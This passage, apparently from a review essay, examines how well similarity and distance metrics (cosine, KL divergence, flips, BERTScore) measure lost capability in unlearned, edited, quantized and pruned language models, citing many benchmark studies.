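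Entropy maximization and negative preference optimization had nearly the same cosine at 1%, but one had twice the entailment score of the other. Someone with only the cosines would call the two equally harmless. The low entailment score doesn't mean that 69% of the answers were wrong, because a strict entailment test should also fail a correct response that adds details that don't follow from the correct answer. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such a response from a model that had forgotten 10% of the authors by negative preference optimization. The response gives an author's date of birth correctly, then invents a star sign, a home city and his parents' jobs.

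When the share of forgotten authors rose from 1% to 10%, the cosine for negative preference optimization fell by half while entailment more than doubled. This time entailment was the misleading measure, since ROUGE, answer probability and token entropy all fell sharply. In one printed example, the model answers that Kingston, Jamaica, has no renowned romance authors and then repeats that the genre is "not well-represented", although the correct answer names one. Perhaps outputs with less content give the entailment model fewer claims to reject, but nobody tested this. Zare Zade and colleagues ran the same method themselves and got the same pattern, but don't discuss it. Their cosine fell from 0.92 to 0.62 and their entailment rose from 0.34 to 0.63.

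Yuan and colleagues also made Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people, then tested the modified models on standard benchmarks and on questions about 20 other people they should still have known. Refusal fine-tuning cut the cosine on the other people to 0.04, but accuracy on grade-school math problems fell only from 75.5% to 74.5%. A method based on gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, kept a cosine of 0.73, but the model's math accuracy fell to 27.1%. The cosine can be accurate for questions about people and still miss changes in abilities those questions don't test, such as arithmetic.

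The unmodified Llama 3 scored 0.98 on the people it should remember and 0.99 on those it should forget, although a model compared with its own output should score 1. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it could come from small differences between two runs. If so, a drop of 0.01 or 0.02 may not indicate degradation.

### Similarity on material the model should forget

Unlearning is supposed to leave answers about retained material unchanged, so the original model is a sensible standard there. On the forget set, unlearning is supposed to remove the original's answers, and high similarity suggests that they remain. Lower similarity isn't always better, though, because the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the material, and such a model may still write sentences much like the original's.

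Yuan and colleagues looked at a model of this kind, trained only on the other 90% of the authors. Its answers about the missing 10% still had an average ROUGE of 0.41 against the correct answers, probably because an answer tends to repeat names and phrases from the question. GPT-4o classed 74% of the model's answers as hallucinations. For example, the model said one author's father was a makeup artist, when the correct answer was a civil engineer.

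Forget efficacy nevertheless counts any similarity as a failure. After negative preference optimization on 1% of the authors, the cosine on the forget set was 0.78, by far the highest of the five scores. Forget efficacy was 0.61, and it would have been 0.70 without the cosine. Entropy maximization produces models that write random characters, and these models do much better on this measure.

Zare Zade and colleagues use cosine similarity only on retained material. For forgetting, they replace it with token entropy and take a harmonic mean, so that a method scores lower if its model babbles. Their method first copies the model and spreads the copy's attention more evenly over the preceding text, which weakens its recall of facts more than its grammar. The original model then learns to imitate this copy on the forget set. When asked to name an author born in Astana on a certain date, the resulting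 model gave a well-formed sentence with the right place and date but the wrong name.

The choice of formula can reverse the conclusion about a method. For entropy maximization on 10% of the authors, Yuan and colleagues report a forget efficacy of 0.95, while Zare Zade and colleagues report 0.46. The four scores that both teams use are nearly identical. Almost all of the difference comes from a token entropy of 0.15, which only Zare Zade and colleagues include in their formula.

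This reflects a disagreement about how a model should answer after forgetting something. Zare Zade and colleagues object that gibberish reveals that information has been removed and may still allow others to extract it. Yuan and colleagues worry that readers may believe and spread fluent false answers. Both objections seem fair, and cosine similarity can't be used to choose between them because it only measures how far an answer has moved from the original model's.

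### Reasoning models

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) extended the benchmark to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They added reasoning to the TOFU answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. To evaluate final answers, they kept ROUGE, token entropy, cosine similarity and entailment. Like Yuan and colleagues, they counted similarity to the original as a failure on the forget set.

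They found that the cosine of the whole text can be misleading for reasoning traces. In their example, the modified model's reasoning opens with the same sentence as the reference, then diverges or leaves out the key content. The shared opening keeps the cosine high even though the reasoning has been lost. This is the only case in either follow-up paper where the researchers explicitly say a high cosine is wrong, and it concerns reasoning traces, which are much longer than TOFU answers.

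Their remedy is to match each step of the reference reasoning with the most similar step in the output and average the similarity scores. BERTScore computes recall the same way, but with tokens instead of steps. They also asked GPT-4o to rate how much of the forgotten answer each reasoning trace still revealed.

These extra checks showed that a model's final answers could move far from the original's while the knowledge remained. One method replaced only the final answers with "I don't know". With this method, a model made to forget 1% of the authors scored 0.92 for forgetting in its answers but 0.08 for forgetting in its reasoning. Yoon and colleagues also found that some models that seemed to have forgotten an answer gave it again when made to skip or shorten their reasoning.

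### Older checks in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing researchers have for years used a before-and-after check called locality. After changing one fact in a model, they ask it unrelated questions and see whether its answers have stayed the same. Cosine similarity on retained material follows the same logic, but a locality check may count a paraphrase as a change.

Locality can miss severe damage to a model, and it can also suggest damage where there is little. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes two edits to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an editing method called ROME. After one edit, locality was a perfect 1, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text was 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%. After the other, locality was 0, but perplexity was 68 and the test score was 70.8%. The paper attributes these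 failures to small samples of unrelated questions and to the simplicity of the questions. It recommends measuring perplexity on a fixed set of human-written sentences instead. Deiseroth and colleagues showed that perplexity can miss small changes in what a model writes, but it can reveal a collapse.

Researchers still use scores of this kind. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a neighborhood score, which checks that an edit hasn't disturbed related facts, and warn that a method can score high trivially. For example, an editor that changes nothing leaves every neighboring fact intact. Similarly, an unlearning method that does nothing keeps a cosine similarity of about 1 on the retain set, so researchers need a separate score for forgetting.

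Editing researchers also report consistency, which they usually compute as the cosine between two TF-IDF vectors. A TF-IDF vector counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight, much like the optional idf weighting in BERTScore. One vector represents the edited model's text about the subject, and the other represents human-written text that fits the new fact. If an edit moves a university to Toronto, the model's text about it should share vocabulary with texts about other things in Toronto. Consistency resembles the unlearning cosine in its arithmetic, but it isn't a before-and-after check because it doesn't use the original model's output.

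## The view that lost capability must be measured against correct answers

In the unlearning studies, similarity was one score among several, and most of the others used correct answers. On a stricter view, only comparison with correct answers can show a loss of capability, because distance from the original model measures how much a model changed, and a change can be an improvement.

Much of the evidence for this view goes back to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a paper that recommends measuring distance. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original models', yet many individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. They call each such change a flip, and under some schemes up to 13.6%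 of answers flipped. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips, and including them on multiple-choice tests would raise the numbers by another 20–40%.

The balance between gains and losses seems odd, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Compression shifts the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with small margins, which are more often wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

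Those rates alone don't make the gains equal the losses. A model that got 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If it chose randomly among the other options, about 18 of those 53 would become right, fewer than the 30 needed to offset the losses. Dutta and colleagues point out that the other options aren't equally likely, so more than a third of the changed answers usually turn out right, but nothing guarantees that the gains will match the losses.

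Dutta and colleagues conclude that researchers should report distance metrics as well as accuracy. Like Deiseroth and colleagues, they want a compressed model to behave as the original did, and they suspect that multiple-choice tests miss damage to free-form writing. They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 grading the replies out of ten. All six compression schemes lowered the score of the 70B Llama 2. One 4-bit version scored 7.02, down from the original's 7.43. When asked to list only books published after 1980, that version included one from 1954.

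This is a good reason not to rely on multiple-choice accuracy, but it doesn't show that distance measures harm. The 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same 4-bit scheme, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. More importantly, they had to grade the replies to find out that quality had dropped. They call flips only a warning that behavior has changed, and say the change may or may not lead to visible degradation.

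### KL divergence and divergent tokens

Counting flips requires an answer key. The other distance metric that Dutta and colleagues recommend, KL divergence, doesn't. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If $p$ is the original model's set of probabilities and $q$ the modified model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

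KL divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Researchers usually average it over many positions. On MMLU, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the number of flips was 0.981, so the two metrics ranked the compressed models in almost the same order.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The original model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the modified model swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081 with natural logarithms. The top choice has changed from A to B, so the model has lost a right answer if A is correct and gained one if B is correct, but the divergence is the same in both cases.

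Swapping the two models usually changes the KL divergence because the formula weights each token by the first model's probability, but this asymmetry does not depend on which model is right.

The divergent token metrics of Deiseroth and colleagues also do not show which model is better. One is the number of tokens before the two models' outputs first diverge, which is the same whichever model writes the text. Another is the number of positions in the original model's text where the compressed model would have chosen a different token, which is how many corrections it would need to reproduce that text.

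A related measure, divergent perplexity, is the compressed model's perplexity on text that the original model wrote. It limits the number of divergent tokens, because a token with more than half the probability is always the top choice, so every divergent token must have a probability of half or less. Over 100 tokens, a divergent perplexity of 1.07 allows at most nine divergent tokens. Divergent perplexity therefore tracks changes in wording better than ordinary perplexity does, but a change in wording can make the output better or worse. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that compressed models sometimes do better on benchmarks, and that the improvement may be real if compression acts as a kind of fine-tuning.

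### Distance and quality in 69 quantized models

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether KL divergence can replace benchmarks for choosing among compressed versions of a model. They collected 28 published versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, which specializes in code. The versions ranged from about 2 to 10 bits per weight. They compared each version's average KL divergence from the 16-bit original, measured on Wikipedia text, with its average score on benchmarks that included coding, instruction following, tool use and mathematics.

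The table gives the rank correlation between KL divergence and benchmark score, with the number of versions in brackets. A correlation of −1 would mean that a version further from the original always scored lower.

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Low KL divergence | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| High KL divergence | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |
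| At least 99% of the original's score | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |

Among versions close to the original, the ones people would normally choose from, Nikolić and colleagues found no reliable relationship between KL divergence and benchmark scores (p = 0.36 for Devstral). They call this range the silent zone. The best-scoring Qwen version, at 0.731, had about six times the KL divergence of the version closest to the original, which scored 0.724. KL divergence looks like a good substitute for benchmarks when all versions are included, but most of that correlation comes from heavily compressed versions that are clearly worse.

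The researchers set the upper limit of the silent zone at a KL value below which the correlation wasn't statistically significant, so the lack of significance there is partly a result of how they defined the zone. To check this, they also selected versions by benchmark score instead of KL divergence, as shown in the last row of the table. The correlation was still close to zero for Qwen and weak for Devstral. It became significant only when they included versions that had lost 2% of the original's score for Devstral, or 2.5% for Qwen.

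The samples are small, though. The 95% interval for the correlation across the 17 Qwen versions runs from −0.53 to +0.54, so a fairly strong relationship could exist. Their scores also span only 2.4 points, and some of that spread must be chance. Even a perfect measure of quality would correlate poorly with scores that differ mainly by chance. The study therefore shows that KL divergence is not a dependable way to choose among good versions, but not that it contains no information about them. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the results, because their company, ByteShape, made 10 of the 28 Qwen versions, including the best-scoring one.

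They tried 14 variants of the measurement, including medians and extreme values of KL divergence, perplexity, agreement on the top token, longer texts, and KL divergence on responses only. In the silent zone, no correlation was stronger than 0.25 in either direction. Three of the variants are the difference, ratio and log ratio of the same two perplexities, which always rank the versions identically, so the evidence is less varied than 14 separate tests would be. Still, these results make it unlikely that using Wikipedia text or a plain average caused the result.

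The usual software can also add errors. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), a standard PyTorch function understated the average KL divergence of two 8-bit models by 19.0% and 4.4%, and was least reliable for the models closest to the original. Nikolić and colleagues used a different program for their main measurements.

Averages over a whole text might hide a relationship on individual prompts, so they also measured KL divergence on the responses to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For five Qwen versions from the silent zone, the typical divergence was 8–22% higher on problems the version failed than on those it passed, a gap too small to identify the failures.

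They then paired another version with each of five others and looked at the problems that only one of the two had solved. The response with the lower KL divergence was the correct one 42.3–49.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. These aren't five independent tests, because all five pairs share a version. That version was further from the original overall than the other five, so picking the lower divergence probably meant rejecting its response most of the time. Still, closeness to the original didn't help to identify the working program.

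### From gains and losses to the score

Nikolić and colleagues explain the silent zone by splitting flips into two kinds, gains (which they call leapfrogs) and losses (drops). Suppose the original model gets $N_o$ of $N$ questions right. The modified model newly gets $g$ questions right and newly gets $l$ wrong, so it has $N_o + g - l$ right answers. Write $v = g + l$ for the volume of flips and $f = g/v$ for the share that are gains. Then $g = fv$ and $l = (1-f)v$, so $g - l = v(2f-1)$. Dividing by $N$ gives

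$$\text{modified score} = \text{original score} + \frac{v\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

Take 200 questions of which the original gets 140 right, for a score of 0.70. With 12 gains and 18 losses, the volume is 30 and $f$ is 12/30, or 0.4. The change is 30 × (−0.2)/200 = −0.03, and the score falls to 0.67. With the same volume, the score can also stay the same or rise:

| Gains | Losses | Volume | $f$ | Modified score |
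|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 12 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

Whenever $f$ is above one half, the modified model is better on these questions, however many answers flipped. The number of flips does limit how far the score can fall. Thirty flips could lower it to 0.55 at worst, and two flips could lower it by at most one point. Very few flips are therefore good evidence that the model lost little capability, at least on the kind of question tested.

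The formula is simple arithmetic, and it is exact for any benchmark where each question is either right or wrong and all questions count equally. It also applies outside compression. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) uses the same counts to compare versions of a prompt, and calls gains minus losses "net change" and gains plus losses "churn".

What Nikolić and colleagues add is a test of which part of the formula KL divergence predicts:

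| Rank correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen3.6, silent zone | Qwen3.6, all | Devstral, silent zone | Devstral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of flips | +0.94 | +0.97 | +0.55 | +0.92 |
| Share of flips that are gains | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.86 |

In the silent zone, versions further from the original had more flips, but the share of those flips that were gains was not significantly related to distance. Across all versions, the share of gains fell as distance grew, because a badly damaged model mostly loses right answers. Distance is therefore a fair guide to harm across the full range, but only because large changes to these models happened to be harmful.

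The relationship also seems to depend on the task. For Qwen in the silent zone, the signs that greater distance meant fewer gains were clearest on visual math problems that the model solved with written reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a small deviation in a calculation can make every later step wrong, whereas many different programs can do the same job.

### How many flips mean anything

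A fall from 0.70 to 0.67 may also be chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which leaves out the questions where the two models agree and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would allow. If the modified model is no worse, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. With 30 flips, 18 or more losses would then occur about 18% of the time, so the fall to 0.67 is weak evidence of degradation. The probability drops just below 5% at 20 losses, which would lower the score to 0.65. Siam and colleagues used 200 SQuAD questions, so even if they had scored the answers for correctness, they could have missed a loss of a few points.

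In their earlier work on flips, Dutta and colleagues treat a 2% difference in accuracy as negligible. Kübler and colleagues criticize this threshold as arbitrary, because with enough questions even a drop of 0.3 points can be clearly real. They also point out that flips occur when nobody has modified the model. When they ran the same Llama 3.1 8B model again on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of the results flipped. With other software or hardware, up to 2.8% did. This happened even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), because computers round numbers and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. Greedy decoding therefore does not guarantee identical text, and rounding could have caused some of the differences in the pruning study.

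They also compared two 8-bit versions of that model. The first used 8-bit numbers for its weights and activations, and the second only for attention and its stored memory of earlier tokens. Their flip rates were almost the same, at 8.71% and 9.03%. The first lost no accuracy, which works out at roughly 1,100 gains and 1,100 losses. The second lost 0.79 points, with roughly 1,040 gains and 1,240 losses, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Anyone who treated a flip rate above 5% as degradation would have rejected both versions.

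Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the background rate in more detail. They ran two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list, on 2,400 decisions each. Restarting the server, changing the software or changing how many requests the server handled together altered 0–0.92% of the decisions. Quantizing the models to 4 bits altered 3.5–5.8%.

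Blagojevich and Sunderland also give the best case against relying on accuracy alone. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model got six fewer right than the original. It missed 436 that the original got right and got 430 right that the original missed. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes a similar balance in a model that judges other models' answers. Quantizing that model to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its verdicts but raised its accuracy by 0.07 points.

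The model is about as capable overall as before, but a company that had checked the original's decisions would now have 436 unexpected errors. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the questions that both models get right. In the 200-question example, that is 122, compared with the original's 140. Like distance, this count is useful for someone who needs the old behavior, but it leaves out the gains.

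### Equal distance, unequal harm

Two studies from September and October 2026 relate distance, flips and accuracy more directly. Both use total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's predictions into the other's. It is 0.2 in the example with tokens A and B.

In September, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, published 120 test runs covering five models, four benchmarks and six levels of precision. The results on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, include both a large distance with almost no loss and a small distance with a clear one:

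| Model and 4-bit method | Total variation | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, uniform | 0.560 | 4.84% | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uniform | 0.215 | 4.08% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | 0.052 | 2.72% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| Mistral 7B, uniform | 0.030 | 4.08% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

The uniform method gives every weight the same precision, while the mixed method keeps more precision for the weights that matter most. On Llama, the uniform version's outputs were four times as far from the original's as the mixed version's were, with no real difference in accuracy. Mistral's outputs changed the least, but its accuracy fell the most. On 1,838 questions, it lost roughly 55 correct answers and gained roughly 20.

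Part of the mismatch comes from the study's design. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation over all possible next tokens after the prompt, but they scored accuracy by comparing the probabilities of the complete answer options. Total variation therefore includes shifts in probability between tokens unrelated to any of the options. The researchers warn that their distances do not establish correctness.

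In their results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the two smallest models kept an accuracy of 62.2% at every level of precision, with no flips, because they answered "true" every time. Since these models never used the questions, they had no capability to lose on this task, and their stable accuracy is not evidence that compression was harmless.

Measuring capability against correct answers works only if the scoring program can find them. Nikolić and colleagues ran into another problem of this kind with MMLU. Qwen3.6 was supposed to give only a letter, but it began to reason instead, and the program often found no answer even when the model could apparently have answered correctly. Across all 28 versions, those further from the original tended to score higher on MMLU (a correlation of +0.39), and the researchers left the test out of the average.

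*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 modified copies of 19 models, covering nine kinds of modification, including quantization, pruning and random noise. Felicio gave the original and modified models the same text and counted how often their top tokens differed, whether or not either token was correct. That rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

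KL divergence was harder to convert into changed tokens because it grows with the square of a small change. If the modified model in the A/B example moves only halfway, to 0.5 for each token, total variation halves to 0.1 but KL divergence falls to a quarter, about 0.020. A few tokens with large changes can therefore account for most of an average. Among pairs of modified copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL divergence put the two copies in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases when the model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when they differed. KL values from different reports are therefore hard to compare. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) similarly found that the same value can be large for two successive stages of training and small for two different types of model.

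Felicio also gives the most striking example of harm differing at the same distance. Two pruning methods moved Google's Gemma-3-4B equally far from the original on grade-school math problems, with a KL divergence of 0.10 and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is activated, raised it by 4.8 points. This is a single comparison on one model, but the gap can't be explained by the model, the task or the distance, which were the same for both methods.

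A large change can be mostly beneficial. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on correct answers paired with reasoning from the wrong problems. Its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the fine-tuning update raised accuracy to 82.9%, largely because compression shrank the update. Most people start with a better model, but if this fine-tuned model is treated as the original, compression flipped at least 59% of its results, nearly all from wrong to right.

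### What carries over to BERTScore and sentence embeddings

None of these studies tested BERTScore or SBERT cosine similarity. They compared next-token probabilities, top choices or the correctness of answers, so their correlations and cutoffs do not apply directly to the similarity of written answers.

BERTScore and SBERT cosine similarity still can't show whether a change made the output better or worse, because they depend only on the two outputs, not on which of them is right. For question answering, an answer key can supply that information. Dialogue has no answer key, but people or a judge model can compare the two replies, and Kübler and colleagues note that wins and losses from such comparisons can replace gains and losses.

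Similarity scores may not even measure the volume of flips. If a modified model rewords a correct answer or replaces one wrong answer with another, similarity falls although nothing has flipped. A flip may also barely lower similarity if the two answers differ by a single word. We therefore can't assume that BERTScore correlates with the volume of flips as strongly as KL divergence does (0.94).

These studies also don't show at what point similarity would stop tracking quality. The two probably fall together in badly damaged models, since an output stuck in a loop is both useless and unlike the original's. For models closer to the original, similarity scores could track quality better than KL divergence does, because they ignore small shifts in probability that never change the text. They could also track it worse, because one changed token early in an answer can make the rest very different.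 The KL cutoffs for the silent zone were 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, a more than twofold difference, so they are unlikely to translate into a BERTScore cutoff. Finding where similarity stops tracking quality would require scoring the written answers of many modified models for both similarity and correctness.

In the pruning study, the heavily pruned models are probably in the range where distance correlates with damage. But ranking selective against reverse pruning by distance assumes that equal distance means equal damage, and in Felicio's example two pruning methods at the same distance differed by 38 points of accuracy.

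## Whether BERTScore notices a wrong answer in question answering

Siam and colleagues used BERTScore for the question-answering half of their similarity score. That half measures lost capability only if BERTScore falls when an answer becomes wrong and stays high when only the wording changes. A high score for an answer whose meaning has changed is a missed change, which hides damage. A low score for a harmless rewording is a false alarm, which suggests damage that isn't there.

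### How a wrong name can outscore a correct paraphrase

A contextual embedding reflects the type of word and the words around it. Two surnames in the same position in a sentence therefore tend to have similar vectors, even though swapping them can make the sentence false. BERTScore also averages similarity over all the tokens in the answer, which reduces the effect of a single wrong name.

Suppose the reference is "Edison invented the phonograph in 1877" and each word is one token. One candidate replaces Edison with Tesla, and another is a correct paraphrase, "The phonograph was Edison's 1877 invention". For illustration, let the two surnames have a similarity of 0.7 and the five unchanged words match perfectly. The false answer then scores (5 + 0.7)/6, or 0.95. The paraphrase scores 0.90 if its words match with an average similarity of 0.9. Rescaling with an illustrative baseline of 0.6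 changes the scores to about 0.88 and 0.75, so the false answer still scores higher.

More generally, if one of $m$ reference tokens has a best match of $s$ and all the others match perfectly, then

$$R = 1 - \frac{1-s}{m}$$

When $s$ is 0.7, a wrong name lowers recall to 0.70 in a one-word answer but only to 0.99 in a thirty-word answer. In this example, the wrong name scores higher than the paraphrase in any answer longer than three words.

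The optional idf weighting helps here, because names are rare. If "Edison" had five times the weight of each other word, the false answer's score would fall to (5 + 5 × 0.7)/10, or 0.85. But the weighting also gives more weight to rare words that a paraphrase replaces with synonyms, so it could cause false alarms.

BERTScore can penalize a difference in precision more than a tenfold error. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared "Revenue increased by 4%" with two other versions of the sentence. The version with 40% scored 0.9764, while the version with 3.56%, which rounds to 4%, scored 0.9639. This happened because the tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens, two of which have no counterpart in the original sentence, whereas "40" is a single token in the same place as "4".

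### Controlled tests with numbers, names and negations

Huang and colleagues built a dataset of financial sentences to find out how common such results are. They changed one number at a time, usually producing nine variants of a sentence, and checked whether BERTScore gave a higher score to the variant whose number was closest to the original than to the one whose number was farthest from it. With standard BERT embeddings, it did so 92% of the time when they changed the numbers at random and 83% when they used fixed rules, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. A version of BERT trained on financial text did about equally well.

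BERTScore therefore does respond to numbers, although the researchers describe it as largely ignoring their size. Their stronger evidence against it comes from comparing pairs of different sentences, where the pair with the smaller numerical change should get the higher score. BERTScore ranked the pairs correctly 67% of the time for random changes and 48% of the time, about chance, for rule-based ones. This test seems unfair because the researchers define a number's value without its unit, so rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion apparently counts as a large change even though the amount is the same.

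The size of a numerical error matters less in question answering. If a treaty dates from 1783, then 1784 is as wrong as 1850. Any wrong number should lower BERTScore more than a harmless rewording does, but the ranking tests don't measure whether this happens.

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of errors. They took English translations of 15 to 25 words and introduced one mistake into each, such as a different name, a wrong number, an antonym or an added "not". They checked whether each metric scored the altered translation lower than the unaltered one. Metrics based on language models did much better than those that count shared words or characters. However, the metrics sometimes did not clearly separate minor slips, such as missing punctuation, from errors that reversed the meaning. BERTScore was sensitive to untranslated words but relatively insensitive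 to a wrong gender.

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) ran the same test on all-mpnet-base-v2, the sentence-embedding model that Siam and colleagues used for dialogue. Replacing a translation with an unrelated one produced a drop of 0.98 on their scale. Negating the original translation produced a drop of only 0.14, even though it reverses the meaning. Changing a name produced a drop of 0.12, and changing a number only 0.01. They also describe an earlier study of 20 sentence pairs, in which sentences and their negations had high BERTScore similarity.

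The researchers then trained the embedding model on pairs of sentences and their negations. After training, the drop in similarity when a sentence was negated rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but the drop when a name was changed fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Training the model to detect negation apparently made it less sensitive to changed names.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for other weaknesses by planting synthetic errors in texts and checking whether the metrics' scores fell accordingly. BERTScore handled truncated summaries badly, which matters for modified models that stop too early.

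BERTScore detects gross damage much more easily. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translations of emotional text from Arabic and Spanish. Translations that badly distorted the sentiment averaged only 8 BERTScore points lower than those that conveyed it correctly, but nonsense translations scored far lower than either. Zhang and colleagues had already compared the rankings from BERTScore, their metric, with human ones and reported that it "finds it difficult to detect factual errors".

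### Agreement with people who judged the answers

These tests used isolated edits, but real answers differ in many ways at once, and most are shorter than the sentences in DEMETR. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) compared several metrics with human judgments of real answer pairs, including 942 from SQuAD and 3,658 from NQ-open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google.

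They separated answer pairs that share no words from pairs that share some. Pairs with no shared words mainly test for false alarms, since a good metric must score "UV" and "ultraviolet" as equivalent. Pairs with some shared words also test for missed changes, because two answers can share words and still disagree. The table gives the correlation with human judgment, where 1 is perfect agreement.

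| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore, untrained | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, trained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

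Untrained BERTScore takes its vectors from standard BERT, as Siam and colleagues did. The trained version takes them from a model further trained to judge sentence similarity. The cross-encoder takes both answers together as input and outputs a similarity score. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms from a dictionary.

On SQuAD answer pairs with words in common, untrained BERTScore did no better than counting the shared words. It was more useful when the answers had no words in common, but METEOR, which uses a dictionary, did better still.

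The NQ-open results are more relevant to lost capability than the SQuAD results because each NQ-open pair consists of a correct answer and a model's prediction, with a human label for whether the prediction was correct. The SQuAD pairs are two answers that people gave to the same question, so a low similarity rating doesn't mean that either is wrong. On NQ-open pairs with shared words, untrained BERTScore had a correlation of only 0.16 with the human labels, less than half that of simple word overlap.

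Answers that contain numbers account for part of this poor result. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, reanalyzed the same data after removing questions whose correct answer contains a number. BERTScore's rank correlation on NQ-open pairs with shared words rose from 0.07 to 0.23. On SQuAD, where only 13% of the data contains numbers, it rose only from 0.47 to 0.50. So this problem affects the SQuAD half of the pruning study less than it would affect a dataset full of dates and quantities.

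Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also report scores for individual answers. For a question about which sports league makes more money, the correct answer was "National Football League", the model answered "the NFL", and untrained BERTScore gave the pair 0.43. For a question about the killer in a television series, the correct answer was "Amma", the model answered "Luke", and the score was 0.23. The model's correct answer scores higher, but 0.43 looks like a serious mismatch, and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject both answers. Pairs this short have little shared text to dilute a difference, so false alarms become the bigger danger.

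Risch and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues applied BERTScore to question answering in 2019 and found that METEOR agreed better with human judgment. In the table, METEOR also agrees better for NQ-open and for SQuAD pairs without shared words, but not for SQuAD pairs with shared words.

For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, in the local language and in English, and people judged whether the answers were correct. They checked how closely each metric's ranking of the models matched the ranking by human judgment. On text questions, the average rank correlation was 0.817 for BERTScore, compared with 0.833 for ROUGE-L, 0.867 for a metric that counts shared character sequences, and 0.733 for BLEU. They suggest that word and character overlap did well because so many of the answers contain names.

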